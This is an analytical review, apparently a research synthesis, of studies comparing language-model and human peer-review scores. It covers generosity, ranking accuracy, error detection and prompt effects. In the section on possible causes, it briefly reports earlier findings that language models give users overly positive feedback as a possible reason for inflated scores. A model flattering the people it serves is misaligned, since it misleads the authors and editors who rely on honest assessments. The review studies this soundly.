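Reviewers also state how confident they are in their judgement, usually on a scale from 1 to 5. Most models, including ones that gave low ratings, reported confidence 0.3 to 0.8 points above the human average.

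### Other studies that found generous scores

An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), tested a single model, GPT-5-mini, on a larger set of 991 papers from ICLR 2023 and 450 from NeurIPS 2022. The model's ratings averaged 6.86, which was 1.16 points above the human average of 5.70. Of the 168 ICLR papers with a human mean of about 6, the model gave an 8 to 95, a 6 to 47, a 5 to 24 and a 3 to the other two. Some of the 8s may be due to the ICLR scale having no 7.

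Zhu and colleagues also calculate that relying on the model's ratings would have let in 479 of 500 rejected papers. This figure overstates the problem, because they counted a 5 as a pass and only a 3 or lower as a rejection, whereas ICLR defined a 5 as just below the acceptance threshold.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest gaps between model and human ratings. On 50 randomly chosen submissions to ICLR 2026, human ratings averaged 4.3, GPT-5's averaged 6.8, and those of the open-weight models Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL both averaged 7.9. The researchers collected the files before revised versions appeared, so the models read the same versions as the reviewers, and revisions can't explain the gaps of 2.5 to 3.6 points.

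Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, found that some models rated papers more generously than human reviewers did, while others matched them well. They had five models review 1,000 papers, 100 from each ICLR and NeurIPS conference between 2021 and 2025, balanced between accepted and rejected papers. With the longer of two prompts, the average ratings, worked out from the reported frequency of each rating, were 6.8 for Qwen3.5-9B, 6.6 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6.5 for Gemma 3 12B, compared with 5.4 for the human reviewers. These averages are rough because the conferences changed their rating scales over the period. DeepSeek-V3 gave 59% of papers an 8, while only 10% of the human ratings were 8s.

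The other two models, GPT-5 and OpenReviewer, averaged 5.5, almost the same as the reviewers. OpenReviewer is a small model that its developers trained on real conference reviews.

Żurawicki and colleagues also added each model to the human panel and measured how agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) changed. At ICLR, adding GPT-5 raised alpha slightly in all five years, for example from 0.367 to 0.390 in 2021. Adding DeepSeek lowered it by about 0.2 in each year.

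### Studies in which models were level or stricter

In *Are Large Language Models Better Peer-Reviewers Than Humans?*, a paper for a September 2025 workshop, Bonifazi, Buratti and colleagues found that models mostly gave lower scores than human reviewers did. They had three models review 400 papers, with 25 accepted and 25 rejected papers chosen at random from each ICLR and NeurIPS between 2021 and 2024. At ICLR, the human reviewers averaged 5.70, compared with 5.53 for GPT-4o mini, 4.50 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 4.38 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. At NeurIPS, the human reviewers averaged 5.42 and the two Gemini models about 4.9. GPT-4o mini averaged 5.50 there, but the difference from the human average was not statistically significant.

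These models are old, but two newer ones were also no more generous than people. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 300 papers from ICLR 2026. Of these, 100 had been rejected, 100 accepted as posters, and 100 accepted as oral presentations, a higher honour. They matched the three groups by topic and removed signs of the decision from the files. The table gives the median rating in each group.

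| | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human mean | 4 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude did not differ significantly from the reviewers on rejected papers or posters, and they were stricter on the orals. Gemini was significantly more generous in every group. It gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8, which neither of the other models ever did.

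*Style over Substance?* (October 2026) tests the newest models in any of these studies, using 504 papers from ICLR 2026. It measures how far each model's rating was from the average of a paper's reviewers, leaving out one reviewer whose rating serves as a human comparison. Converted to ICLR's scale of 0 to 10, the average distance was about 1.2 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1.9 for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, compared with 1.7 for the omitted reviewer. These distances ignore direction, so they don't show whether GPT-5.5 and Gemini were too generous or too strict. Claude's ratings can't have been more than about 1.2 points too high or too low on average, because a mean difference is never larger than the mean absolute difference.

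The next table collects the mean gaps. Those for Żurawicki and colleagues come from the averages worked out above.

| Study | Papers | Model | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | NeurIPS 2022 | Llama 3.3 70B | +2.43 |
| | ICLR 2023 | Llama 3.3 70B | +1.50 |
| | ICLR 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | +1.81 |
| | ICLR 2023 | GPT-5.4 | −0.45 |
| | ICLR 2025 | GPT-5.4 | −0.54 |
| Zhu and colleagues | ICLR 2023, NeurIPS 2022 | GPT-5-mini | +1.16 |
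| Fichtl and colleagues | ICLR 2026 | GPT-5 | +2.5 |
| | ICLR 2026 | Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-VL | +3.6 |
| Żurawicki and colleagues | ICLR and NeurIPS 2021–2025 | Qwen3.5-9B | +1.4 |
| | same | DeepSeek-V3 | +1.2 |
| | same | Gemma 3 12B | +1.1 |
| | same | GPT-5, OpenReviewer | +0.1 |
| Bonifazi and colleagues | ICLR 2021–2024 | GPT-4o mini | −0.17 |
| | same | Gemini 1.5 Flash | −1.32 |
| | same | Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.20 |
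| | NeurIPS 2021–2024 | GPT-4o mini | +0.08 |
| | same | Gemini 1.5 Flash | −0.55 |
| | same | Gemini 2.0 Flash | −0.54 |

### Why the studies disagree

The prompt probably affects how generous a model's ratings are more than anything else, because results for the same model differ so much between studies. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-4o-mini gave 72% of NeurIPS 2022 papers an 8 or higher. In Bonifazi and colleagues' study, it gave no paper more than a 7, although both samples had equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers. Bonifazi and colleagues had told the models to act as rigorous reviewers, apply the conference's acceptance rate, and reject outright any paper that was unsound, badly presented or unoriginal.

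GPT-5's scores were 2.5 points higher than the reviewers' in one study and matched them in another. Part of the difference between the studies may come from the ICLR 2026 scale, which had no score of 5. But the prompt alone can also shift GPT-5's scores. Its average was 5.5 with the longer of Żurawicki and colleagues' two prompts and 6.1 with the shorter one.

The effect of a given prompt is hard to predict. Zhu and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to be critical, and it still gave an 8 to half of the ICLR 2023 papers it rated. In the later benchmark, the same model gave an 8 or higher to only 21% of papers from the same conference. That sample also covered every level of decision, so weaker papers are unlikely to explain the lower scores.

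Among models given the same prompt, generosity varies a lot by developer. Google's recent models were more generous than OpenAI's in both of the 2026 studies that compared them directly, and GPT-5.4's scores were close to or below human reviewers' scores in both. However, older Gemini models were the strictest in Bonifazi and colleagues' study, so neither company's models are consistently generous or strict.

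No venue gets higher scores from every model. Llama and GPT-4o-mini were more generous at NeurIPS 2022 than at either year of ICLR, while the Gemini models gave fewer papers an 8 there. The rating scale may explain some of this, because NeurIPS 2022 allowed a 7 and ICLR didn't. That could be why Claude Haiku 4.5 gave an 8 or more to 47% of papers at ICLR 2023 but to almost none at NeurIPS.

The gap between model and human ratings also varies by research area, though the studies only partly agree on how. Li and colleagues found larger gaps for machine learning systems and causal reasoning, and smaller ones for reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues also found fairly close agreement on reinforcement learning, but wider differences on theory, optimisation and the social aspects of machine learning.

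### The share of weak papers

The gap between model and reviewer ratings is usually larger when a sample has more weak papers. In Fichtl and colleagues' data, Llama 4 Scout rated accepted papers 2.8 points higher than the reviewers did and rejected papers 4.4 points higher. For GPT-5 the gaps were 2.1 and 2.8. If accepted papers had made up 75% of the sample instead of 42%, the overall gap would have been about half a point smaller for Llama and about 0.2 points smaller for GPT-5. These changes are small compared with the differences between prompts.

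The share of weak papers matters most when a model gives every paper nearly the same score. When given only the text, Alharbi's two models averaged 7.0 to 7.2 on every group of papers. Human reviewers averaged 3.4 on clear rejections and 6.8 on clear accepts, so the models' scores were more than 3.5 points above the human average for the rejections but close to it for the accepts.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5-mini overrates weak papers and is better calibrated on strong ones. It scored ICLR papers with a human mean of 3.5 2.48 points above that mean, and those with a human mean of 7.5 0.34 points below it. But they grouped the papers by human mean, so some of this pattern is regression to the mean. If papers average 5 and the variances match ICLR 2025, a perfect judge would score the weak papers about 0.75 points above their human mean and the strong ones about 1.25 below it. GPT-5-mini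 scored the weak papers 1.7 points higher than a perfect judge would and the strong ones 0.9 higher, which suggests it is generous to both.

Sharma and colleagues grouped papers in a way that avoids this problem and still found that fully generated reviews had higher scores than human reviews at every level of quality.

The same effect can make a model look too strict. Three quarters of the ICLR 2025 papers in Li and colleagues' sample were accepted, and half were in the top two categories, so many had probably been lucky with their reviewers. If their mean human ratings averaged one point above those of all submissions, a perfect judge would score the sample below the reviewers by about a third of a point, using the reliability of ratings after discussion, or half a point, using their reliability before it. GPT-5.4's gap of −0.54 may therefore reflect little or no real strictness. The same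 is true of the low scores that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 gave to the orals in Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's study.

Selecting highly rated papers pushes every model's gap downwards, so it can't explain why Llama and Gemini were generous. Their gaps would probably be larger on an ordinary set of submissions. Selection also can't explain most of the strictness in Bonifazi and colleagues' study, because half of their papers had been rejected and Gemini 1.5 Flash still scored ICLR papers 1.3 points lower than the reviewers did.

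### Other fields and grant proposals

There is less evidence from outside machine learning, but it also suggests that models are more generous. Li, Zhao and Sun (2026, *New Biotechnology*) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-Plus on 763 biotechnology preprints (manuscripts posted online before journal review), 398 of which had public human reviews. The models were more lenient than the human reviewers overall, and less likely to criticise a paper's positioning or ask for more citations.

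The same study includes 12 grant proposals, which the researchers supplied themselves. On a scale from 1 to 4, where higher is better, the models' ratings clustered between 3.2 and 3.8, compared with a human average of 2.5. The gap of 0.7 to 1.3 points is equivalent to about two to four points on a scale from 1 to 10. Twelve proposals from one team, three of them resubmissions, are too few to show how models rate proposals in general, but they suggest that models' generosity isn't limited to finished papers.

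In medicine, *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* compares recommendations instead of scores, using 300 ophthalmology manuscripts.

| Recommendation | Human reviewers | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 73% | 2% | 2% |
| Accept with major revisions | 23% | 68% | 31% |
| Accept with minor revisions | 3% | 30% | 66% |
| Accept | 1% | 0% | 0% |

This difference would matter much more to an editor than a point or two on a rating scale, because the models would have rejected almost no manuscripts. Both models also avoided unconditional acceptance, so they mostly recommended revisions whatever the reviewers thought.

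### Possible causes

One common explanation is that developers train chatbots partly on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer agreeable ones. Zhu and colleagues point to earlier research in which language models gave users overly positive feedback. The explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tests it directly. A direct test would compare versions of one model with and without this part of its training, using the same prompt and papers.

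In Żurawicki and colleagues' study, the average score from OpenReviewer, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on real reviews, matched the human average, while two general-purpose models of similar size were more than a point too high. This is indirect evidence, and it shows only that training affects generosity, not what causes it. Training on real reviews teaches a model which scores reviewers usually give, which would correct generosity whatever the cause.

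Models may also be generous because they see one paper at a time. Conference reviewers usually read several submissions and know that most will be rejected, whereas a model may compare a paper with all the text it was trained on, including much weaker writing. Zhu and colleagues partly tested this by giving GPT-5-mini a reference paper for each point on the scale, one that all of its reviewers had given that rating. They told the model to award a rating only if the new paper was better than the reference paper for that rating.

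| Rating of ICLR 2023 papers | Without reference papers | With reference papers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1% | 3% |
| 5 | 2% | 15% |
| 6 | 31% | 32% |
| 8 | 66% | 50% |

With reference papers and an instruction to be critical, the model's average score fell from about 7.3 to 6.8, but half of the papers still got an 8. The lack of a standard of comparison may therefore account for some of the generosity, though the instruction may have caused part of the drop. Instructions alone can lower scores more. When Zhu and colleagues told the model to act as the harshest member of the committee and assume that most submissions were flawed, the share of 8s fell to 7%.

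Bonifazi and colleagues also mentioned the acceptance rate in their prompt, and their models gave low scores. But the same prompt demanded rigour, so we can't tell which instruction made the difference.

Models might also be generous because they miss flaws. This explanation has been tested more, with mixed results. Fichtl and colleagues split the reviews of each paper into separate concerns and checked how many of the human reviewers' concerns each model had also raised. Llama 4 Scout raised 22% of the concerns that the researchers' method classed as essential, Qwen3-VL raised 26%, and GPT-5 raised 46%. The two models that missed more were also the more generous ones, which fits this explanation.

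But GPT-5's scores were still 2.5 points too high, although it didn't miss more problems than people do. Its reviews covered more of the human reviewers' concerns than another human review typically did, largely because they were longer. After a correction for length, they covered about as many. GPT-5 therefore gave good scores even when its reviews listed the problems.

Żurawicki and colleagues' results also suggest that finding flaws and lowering the score for them are separate skills, so generous models don't simply miss flaws. For papers from 2025, they measured what share of the weaknesses in the human reviews each model also mentioned. Qwen3.5-9B mentioned 84%, though its scores were 1.4 points too generous across all years. OpenReviewer mentioned only 73% and GPT-5 mentioned 93%, yet both scored papers at about the same level as the reviewers. These percentages are imperfect measures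 because another model, Gemma 3 12B, decided whether two points matched, and a longer list is more likely to include any given weakness.

Models overlook unclear presentation more than other flaws. In Zhu and colleagues' study, 24% of the weaknesses that people raised were about clarity of presentation, compared with 5% of GPT-5-mini's. Zhu and colleagues suggest that models can follow badly written text more easily than people can. But this can't be the main reason models are generous. In Li and colleagues' benchmark, the share of criticisms about clarity was 15 percentage points lower for GPT-5.4 than for the reviewers, yet GPT-5.4 was one of the strictest models tested.

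## Can the scores tell strong papers from weak ones?

A model that scores papers generously can still tell strong ones from weak ones if its scores rise enough with quality to be distinguishable from noise. GPT-4o and several open-weight models largely can't do this. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 usually score accepted papers above rejected ones, perhaps nearly as often as the noise in conference decisions allows, but they don't distinguish good papers from the best ones.

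### Reviewers who use a model, and a model on its own

The largest set of evidence comes from real reviews that people wrote with a model's help. Sharma and colleagues collected over 125,000 reviews from the machine learning conferences ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each review a language model had written, and classed a review as model-assisted if the estimate was above 15%. The model-written text they used for comparison came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so they may have missed reviewers who used other models.

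At ICLR 2024 and 2025, model-assisted reviews gave higher ratings than other reviews, by 0.25 points for most papers and by 0.63 points for papers that contained a lot of model-written text. The larger gap could reflect favouritism towards machine-written papers, but those papers also had lower human ratings, so Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper. Among 10,945 papers with at least one assisted and one unassisted review, the assisted ratings were 0.24 points higher on ordinary papers and 0.34 points higher on papers with model-written text. The 0.10-point difference between these gaps was not statistically significant (p = 0.058).

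Most of the apparent favouritism came from leniency towards weak papers of every kind. Among papers that one randomly chosen unassisted reviewer had rated 3 or lower, assisted reviewers gave ratings 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than the other unassisted reviewers did. The two groups of reviewers rated better papers about the same. Papers with model-written text benefited from the leniency more often because they made up 6.2% of the lowest-rated group of papers and 2.2% of the highest-rated. The leniency also makes weak papers harder to tell from strong ones, because it moves their scores closer together.

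Sharma and colleagues also checked how often a reviewer's rating agreed with the final decision to accept or reject. Unassisted ratings agreed 77.7% of the time and assisted ratings 73.8%. The difference was largest for weak and middling papers. Among papers the randomly chosen reviewer had rated 5, nearly all of the assisted reviewers' disagreements with the decision (91.6%) were recommendations to accept papers ICLR rejected, so generosity explains more of the difference than random error does.

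Comparing reviews of the same paper controls for differences between papers, but not between reviewers. Reviewers who use a model may already be more lenient or less interested in the paper. To see how a model reviews without a person, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review 540 papers from ICLR 2025. The prompt included the conference's guidelines but no instruction to be lenient or harsh.

GPT-4o's ratings were almost all between 6 and 7, regardless of how a randomly chosen human reviewer had rated the paper. On papers without much model-written text, its ratings averaged 1.62 points above the human ones, more than six times the gap for reviewers who used a model. Those reviewers' ratings also separated strong papers from weak ones much better than GPT-4o's did. The reason isn't clear from the data. The reviewers may have lowered the rating that the model suggested, asked it to be more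 critical, or used it only to expand a review they had already thought through.

GPT-4o probably did give stronger papers somewhat higher scores, though. In a separate sample of accepted papers, its ratings were only 0.71 points above the human ones. Human ratings of accepted ICLR papers average about 1.3 points more than those of all submissions, so for the gap to shrink by 0.9, GPT-4o must have rated the accepted papers about 0.4 points higher than submissions overall. Even a perfect judge would rate them only 0.6 to 0.9 points higher, because some of the accepted papers were lucky with their reviewers. By this rough estimate, GPT-4o detected about half of the real difference in quality.

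GPT-4o could hardly pick out strong papers from the manuscripts, but it did much better in another experiment, where it had human reviews and scores. Sharma and colleagues gave it all the reviews of 230 ICLR 2025 papers and asked for the area chair's decision. It recommended accepting only 44, all of which were among the 107 that ICLR had accepted.

### Two models that scored every group alike

Alharbi found that two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B from January 2025 and Pixtral Large from November 2024, were even worse at telling strong papers from weak ones. Each model reviewed 165 ICLR 2026 papers three times, and Alharbi averaged the three scores for each paper. The papers were the 150 clear rejects, borderline papers and clear accepts, plus 15 others whose submitted versions had survived in the Internet Archive.

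The human averages rose from 3.4 to 5.4 to 6.8 across the three main groups, while both models' averages stayed at about 7 when they had only the text. Adding the figures raised Qwen's averages to between 7.5 and 8.1, with the highest for the archived papers, which reviewers had given an average of only 5.6. Pixtral's averages rose by at most 0.2 points.

Most of the papers came from the extremes, and most of the accepted ones were final versions. Both features should have made the groups easier to tell apart, so neither can explain why the scores barely changed.

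Alharbi also had Qwen act as an editor that read the manuscript and a pair of reviews, then accepted or rejected the paper. Its decisions matched ICLR's in 60.6% of cases, the same rate as a rule that accepted any paper with an average model score of at least 6. That rule accepts almost all papers when nearly every score is above 6.

One possible reason for flat scores is that the models don't check what they read. To test this, Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of the manuscripts. Some errors changed a number in the abstract so that it no longer matched the results, such as a claimed speed-up of 2.5 times where the results gave 2.25. Others reversed a conclusion or misdescribed a figure. The evidence against each false statement stayed in the manuscript, so a careful reader could have found it. A review got credit only if it identified where the error was and what was wrong.

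The models found 12.1% of the errors with an ordinary reviewing prompt, and 22.2% when they were also instructed to check the abstract against the results and the figures against their descriptions. With the ordinary prompt, Pixtral caught about two thirds of the invalid statistical claims, such as a "significant" result with a p-value of 0.08, but neither model noticed any of the reversed trends. When the models were given the figures, they detected fewer errors and gave higher scores. Half of the reviews written from text alone described figures the model had never received.

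These detection rates have no human baseline, and busy reviewers might also miss many small contradictions. Pixtral also proposed the errors and judged whether the reviews had found them. Alharbi rechecked 63 of its judgements and agreed with 92% of them, so the grading is probably sound. The errors proposed by one model may still differ from the ones that scientists make.

Alharbi also tested whether author prestige raised the models' scores, and it didn't. Qwen's average was 7.43 without author names, 7.44 with famous institutions and 7.38 with obscure, invented ones. This is limited evidence against bias, because when a model gives nearly every paper the same score, prestige can make little difference.

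Scores can be compressed into a narrow range without being high. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) reports that average scores from AgentReview, a system in which language models play the reviewers, fell mainly between 4 and 6. The paper suggests that the instructions the system gives its reviewers probably explain the lack of high scores. A prompt can therefore stop models from scoring too generously without widening the range of their scores.

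### Newer models separate accepted from rejected papers

The models in these studies were at least a year and a half old by the autumn of 2026. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez tested three newer ones, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and all three rated accepted papers from ICLR 2026 significantly higher than rejected ones. Each model reviewed each paper once, without internet access, and the researchers chose models whose training data ended before the papers were submitted. The accepted and rejected papers were also matched by topic, so the models couldn't separate them by favouring a fashionable subject.

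A statistically significant difference can still be small. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez don't report how well the models ranked the papers, but this can be calculated from their test statistic, U. U is the number of pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper in which the accepted paper scored higher, with ties counting as half. Dividing U by the total number of pairs gives the share that the model ordered correctly, where 50% is chance.

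The table assumes that the tests compared 5,000 pairs, from 100 accepted and 50 rejected papers, but this number is slightly uncertain. The study lists 200 accepted and 100 rejected papers, but its U values and p-values are consistent with each other only if the tests covered half as many of each.

| | U | Accepted paper scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| Human mean | 4,580 | 92% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3,932 | 79% |
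| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3,753 | 75% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3,449.5 | 69% |

The human figure is almost the same as the 93% that Huang calculated from a larger set of ICLR ratings. But it isn't a fair target for a model, because the human ratings largely determined which papers ICLR accepted. Even a perfect judge would disagree with some of those decisions. If the distributions are normal and the ratings are as reliable as ICLR 2025's, such a judge would match the decisions on roughly 80% of the pairs, so GPT-5.4 may have been close to the limit and Claude not far behind.

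This is better than any older model's result, but two things may make the new models look better than they are. The accepted papers were probably final versions, since the researchers had to remove signs of the decision from the files. The 80% limit also assumes that decisions depend only on the ratings. If area chairs add good judgement of their own, a perfect judge would agree with them more than 80% of the time.

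Human ratings separated papers accepted as posters from those accepted as oral presentations, but none of the three models' scores did. Each model's median score was the same for both groups. This is partly because the models could give only even numbers and never used 0 or 10, which left four scores, so two papers of somewhat different quality often got the same one. The human averages could take many more values.

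The human ratings had an unfair advantage here too, because they influenced which papers became orals. The choice of orals is also very noisy. The two NeurIPS committees in 2021 barely agreed on which papers deserved special presentations. A model that can't predict which papers become orals may still recognise excellent work, as Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez acknowledge. But the result does rule out using these scores to pick the best papers the way ICLR's reviewers would.

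Fichtl and colleagues found a similar contrast between models on their 50 papers from ICLR 2026. Human reviewers rated the accepted papers 1.53 points above the rejected ones. GPT-5 separated the groups by 0.87 points, while the open-weight models Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL barely separated them. A perfect judge would separate them by only about 0.75 to 1 point if the ratings were as reliable as ICLR 2025's, so GPT-5's result is about as good as anyone could expect, although Fichtl and colleagues describe it as reproducing roughly half of the human gap. With only 50 papers, GPT-5's true gap could be half a point higher or lower.

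The same data show why the spread of a judge's scores has to be considered together with how well they rank the papers. Llama's scores had a standard deviation of 0.8 points and Qwen3-VL's had 0.7, close to the 0.7 estimated earlier for a perfect judge at ICLR 2025. But this variation was almost unrelated to which papers ICLR accepted, so stretching the scores over a wider range would not make them better at separating accepted papers from rejected ones.

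### Reviews that people prefer to human ones

Results like Alharbi's seem hard to reconcile with the experience of many researchers, who find that current models write excellent reviews. The strongest evidence for their view comes from King and Worthington, who compared the models with strong human reviews. Their 124 manuscripts came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before journal submission. The experts had written 134 reviews between 2019 and 2026, and 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

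In one condition, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript with the experts' instructions and no tools. In the other, it had a prompt designed for it and could search the web. GPT-5.5 then compared each of Claude's reviews with the expert's (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*). It first decided which of seven areas, such as methods, framing and sources, applied to the manuscript. It then ranked the two reviews overall and in each area, and rated each review from 0 to 10. It saw every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

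Claude's reviews with web search won 132 of the 134 comparisons, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). In the other two, GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order of the reviews changed. GPT-5.5 made these comparisons without seeing the manuscripts, but giving it the manuscripts in a later check made almost no difference.

Three former journal editors also compared ten pairs of reviews each, without knowing which were Claude's, and preferred Claude's in 26 of 30 comparisons. In a separate check against the manuscripts, 5.5% of the assessments in Claude's reviews were incorrect (57 of 1,039), compared with 15.9% in the experts' reviews (152 of 956). Claude wrote the reviews in this check without web access.

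The other major piece of evidence is *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system that reviewed all 22,977 papers for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's 2026 conference (AAAI-26). The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to test calculations and search the web for related work, and it criticised and revised its own draft. The reviews took less than a day in total and cost under a dollar per paper.

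Biswas and colleagues then invited authors, reviewers and chairs to rate individual human and AI reviews by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. They received 5,834 responses. The AI reviews did better on six of nine criteria. The table gives the reported differences, and the sign shows which kind of review did better.

| Criterion | AI advantage |
|---|---|
| Identifying technical errors | +0.67 |
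| Raising points not previously considered | +0.61 |
| Suggesting improvements to presentation | +0.54 |
| Suggesting improvements to research design | +0.49 |
| Thoroughness | +0.48 |
| Avoiding wrong or unhelpful suggestions | −0.11 |
| Avoiding technical errors of its own | −0.22 |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | −0.38 |

About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% didn't. Authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers and chairs. But everyone knew which reviews were the AI's, and people chose whether to respond. Authors sent in 2,500 responses about human reviews and only 575 about AI ones, so those with strong opinions may have strongly influenced the result.

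Biswas and colleagues also tested the system on 783 flaws planted in papers from the previous year's conference. It found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. Both figures are far above Alharbi's 12% and 22%, but the two studies used different planted flaws, so their results aren't directly comparable. The difference between the system and the single prompt still shows that a model can find more flaws than it reports in its first attempt at a review.

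### What the critics object to

In *Is AI review better than human review?*, the computational biologist Heng Li (2026) objects that King and Worthington used one AI model to judge another, and that AI models tend to make similar judgments. King and Worthington anticipated part of this problem. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that Claude's reviews kept their advantage when the human reviews were of similar length or had been rewritten in an AI style, so length and familiar phrasing alone don't explain GPT-5.5's preference for them.

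Rewriting a review changes its style but not its points, and models may also agree on the points. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed individual criticisms of papers from Nature-family journals. Two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped in 21.0% of their criticisms, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers. GPT-5.5 may therefore have preferred Claude's reviews partly because they made points that its own reviews would also have made.

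The editors' choices are better evidence against this objection, because people made them. But Li points out that the editors hadn't read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would, so they couldn't properly judge the scientific depth of the comments. A confident, specific criticism looks good to someone who can't tell whether it is right. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects, that a model generated the dimensions of the comparison, and that few of the papers were qualitative.

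Checking individual claims against the manuscripts settles some of this, but the evidence is again mixed. The scientists in the Nature-family study found that AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often important and well supported. Dolan mentions two other studies with opposite results. At the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 manuscripts. At a cardiology journal, two editors who didn't know the source of the reviews rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria.

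Li's larger complaint is that journals usually require authors to answer every point in a review, so a list of 30 comments that misses the main scientific issue wastes a great deal of their time. AAAI-26 didn't require authors to answer the AI reviews point by point, so its survey provides little evidence about that burden. The authors it surveyed preferred the AI reviews on most criteria. Because this survey was by far the largest of its kind, Li goes too far in concluding that AI reviews are generally not better when researchers ask authors or reviewers. Li cites a study in which authors preferred human reviews on everything except clarity and politeness. Still, the most common complaint in the AAAI-26 survey's written responses, and the one that matters most for scores, was that the AI reviews were poor at judging a paper's novelty, significance and likely impact.

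### Why useful comments don't establish informative scores

Neither King and Worthington nor Biswas and colleagues tested whether a model's scores put papers in the right order. AAAI-26 deliberately left scores and recommendations out of its AI reviews. The experts at rapidPeer were told to help authors revise and not to focus on whether a paper met a particular standard. GPT-5.5 scored the reviews from 0 to 10, but not the manuscripts. King and Worthington say that they did not evaluate decisions about what to publish.

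Researchers can test whether comments are useful by comparing two reviews of the same paper, but to test whether scores are informative, they have to compare the scores of different papers. Suppose one paper has a flaw that invalidates its main experiment, and another has three small gaps that its authors could fill in a week. A model could describe all the problems accurately, please both sets of authors, and give both papers a 7. Its reviews would win every comparison of the kind King and Worthington made, but its scores wouldn't help anyone choose between the papers.

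Scoring a paper well also requires deciding how much each problem matters, which is not needed to write a good list of comments. The AAAI-26 system was weakest at this. Its reviews overemphasised minor issues, and of the flaws Biswas and colleagues planted, it found 76% of those affecting correctness but only 45% of those affecting significance. Among the reviewers and chairs who responded, 47% said the AI review had found problems a person would have had difficulty catching, but only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

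Some evidence suggests that the content of AI reviews also varies too little with the quality of the paper. *PRISM* (2026) compares reviews of accepted and rejected papers on measures such as how many critical flaws they identify. Human reviewers identified more flaws in rejected papers than in accepted ones and judged them less novel. For five automated reviewing systems, almost none of the differences were significant. The comparison favours human reviewers because their reviews influenced the decisions, but it suggests that these systems write much the same kind of review regardless of the paper.

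A model's scores can also be informative even when its comments differ from those of human reviewers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted the weaknesses listed in reviews into 14 themes and found that missing comparisons with earlier methods came up more often in the models' reviews, while computing costs came up more often in the human ones. The scores from GPT-5.4 and Claude still separated accepted papers from rejected ones fairly well.

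Researchers therefore can't reliably judge a model's scores by the quality of its comments, and have to test the scores directly. When Baumann and colleagues did so in 2026, human scores predicted acceptance better than AI scores did.

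## Can prompting, rescaling or averaging correct the scores?

Prompting and rescaling can remove most of a language model's tendency to score papers too high, but they do little to improve how it ranks them. Averaging, comparing papers in pairs and fitting small models can improve the ranking, though the gains on manuscripts have been modest so far.

Qin and colleagues ran the largest test of prompts. Four models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5 mini) scored 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions with one standard prompt. All four gave scores that were too high, by an average of 1.2 to 1.7 points on papers with middling human means, where regression to the mean has little effect. DeepSeek-V3.2 then scored the same papers with nine other prompts.

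| Prompt for DeepSeek-V3.2 | Mean gap | Mean absolute error | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic review form | 1.460 | 1.577 | 0.377 |
| Adding reviewer guidelines | 1.397 | 1.526 | 0.392 |
| Adding rules on conduct and ethics | 1.399 | 1.528 | 0.399 |
| Adding an area chair's selectivity | 0.199 | 0.942 | 0.387 |
| Past averages and marking down | 0.052 | 0.961 | 0.321 |
| Standard | 1.330 | 1.464 | 0.423 |
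| Constructive | 1.295 | 1.449 | 0.389 |
| Critical | 0.748 | 1.115 | 0.403 |
| Domain expert | 1.362 | 1.495 | 0.415 |
| Quick | 1.359 | 1.490 | 0.407 |

The area chair prompt told the model to reserve ratings of 6 or more for papers with clear novelty, sound methods and strong evaluation, and to choose the lower of two adjacent scores when undecided. It cut the mean gap from 1.460 with the basic prompt to 0.199 and the error from 1.577 to 0.942, but raised the Spearman correlation only from 0.377 to 0.387.

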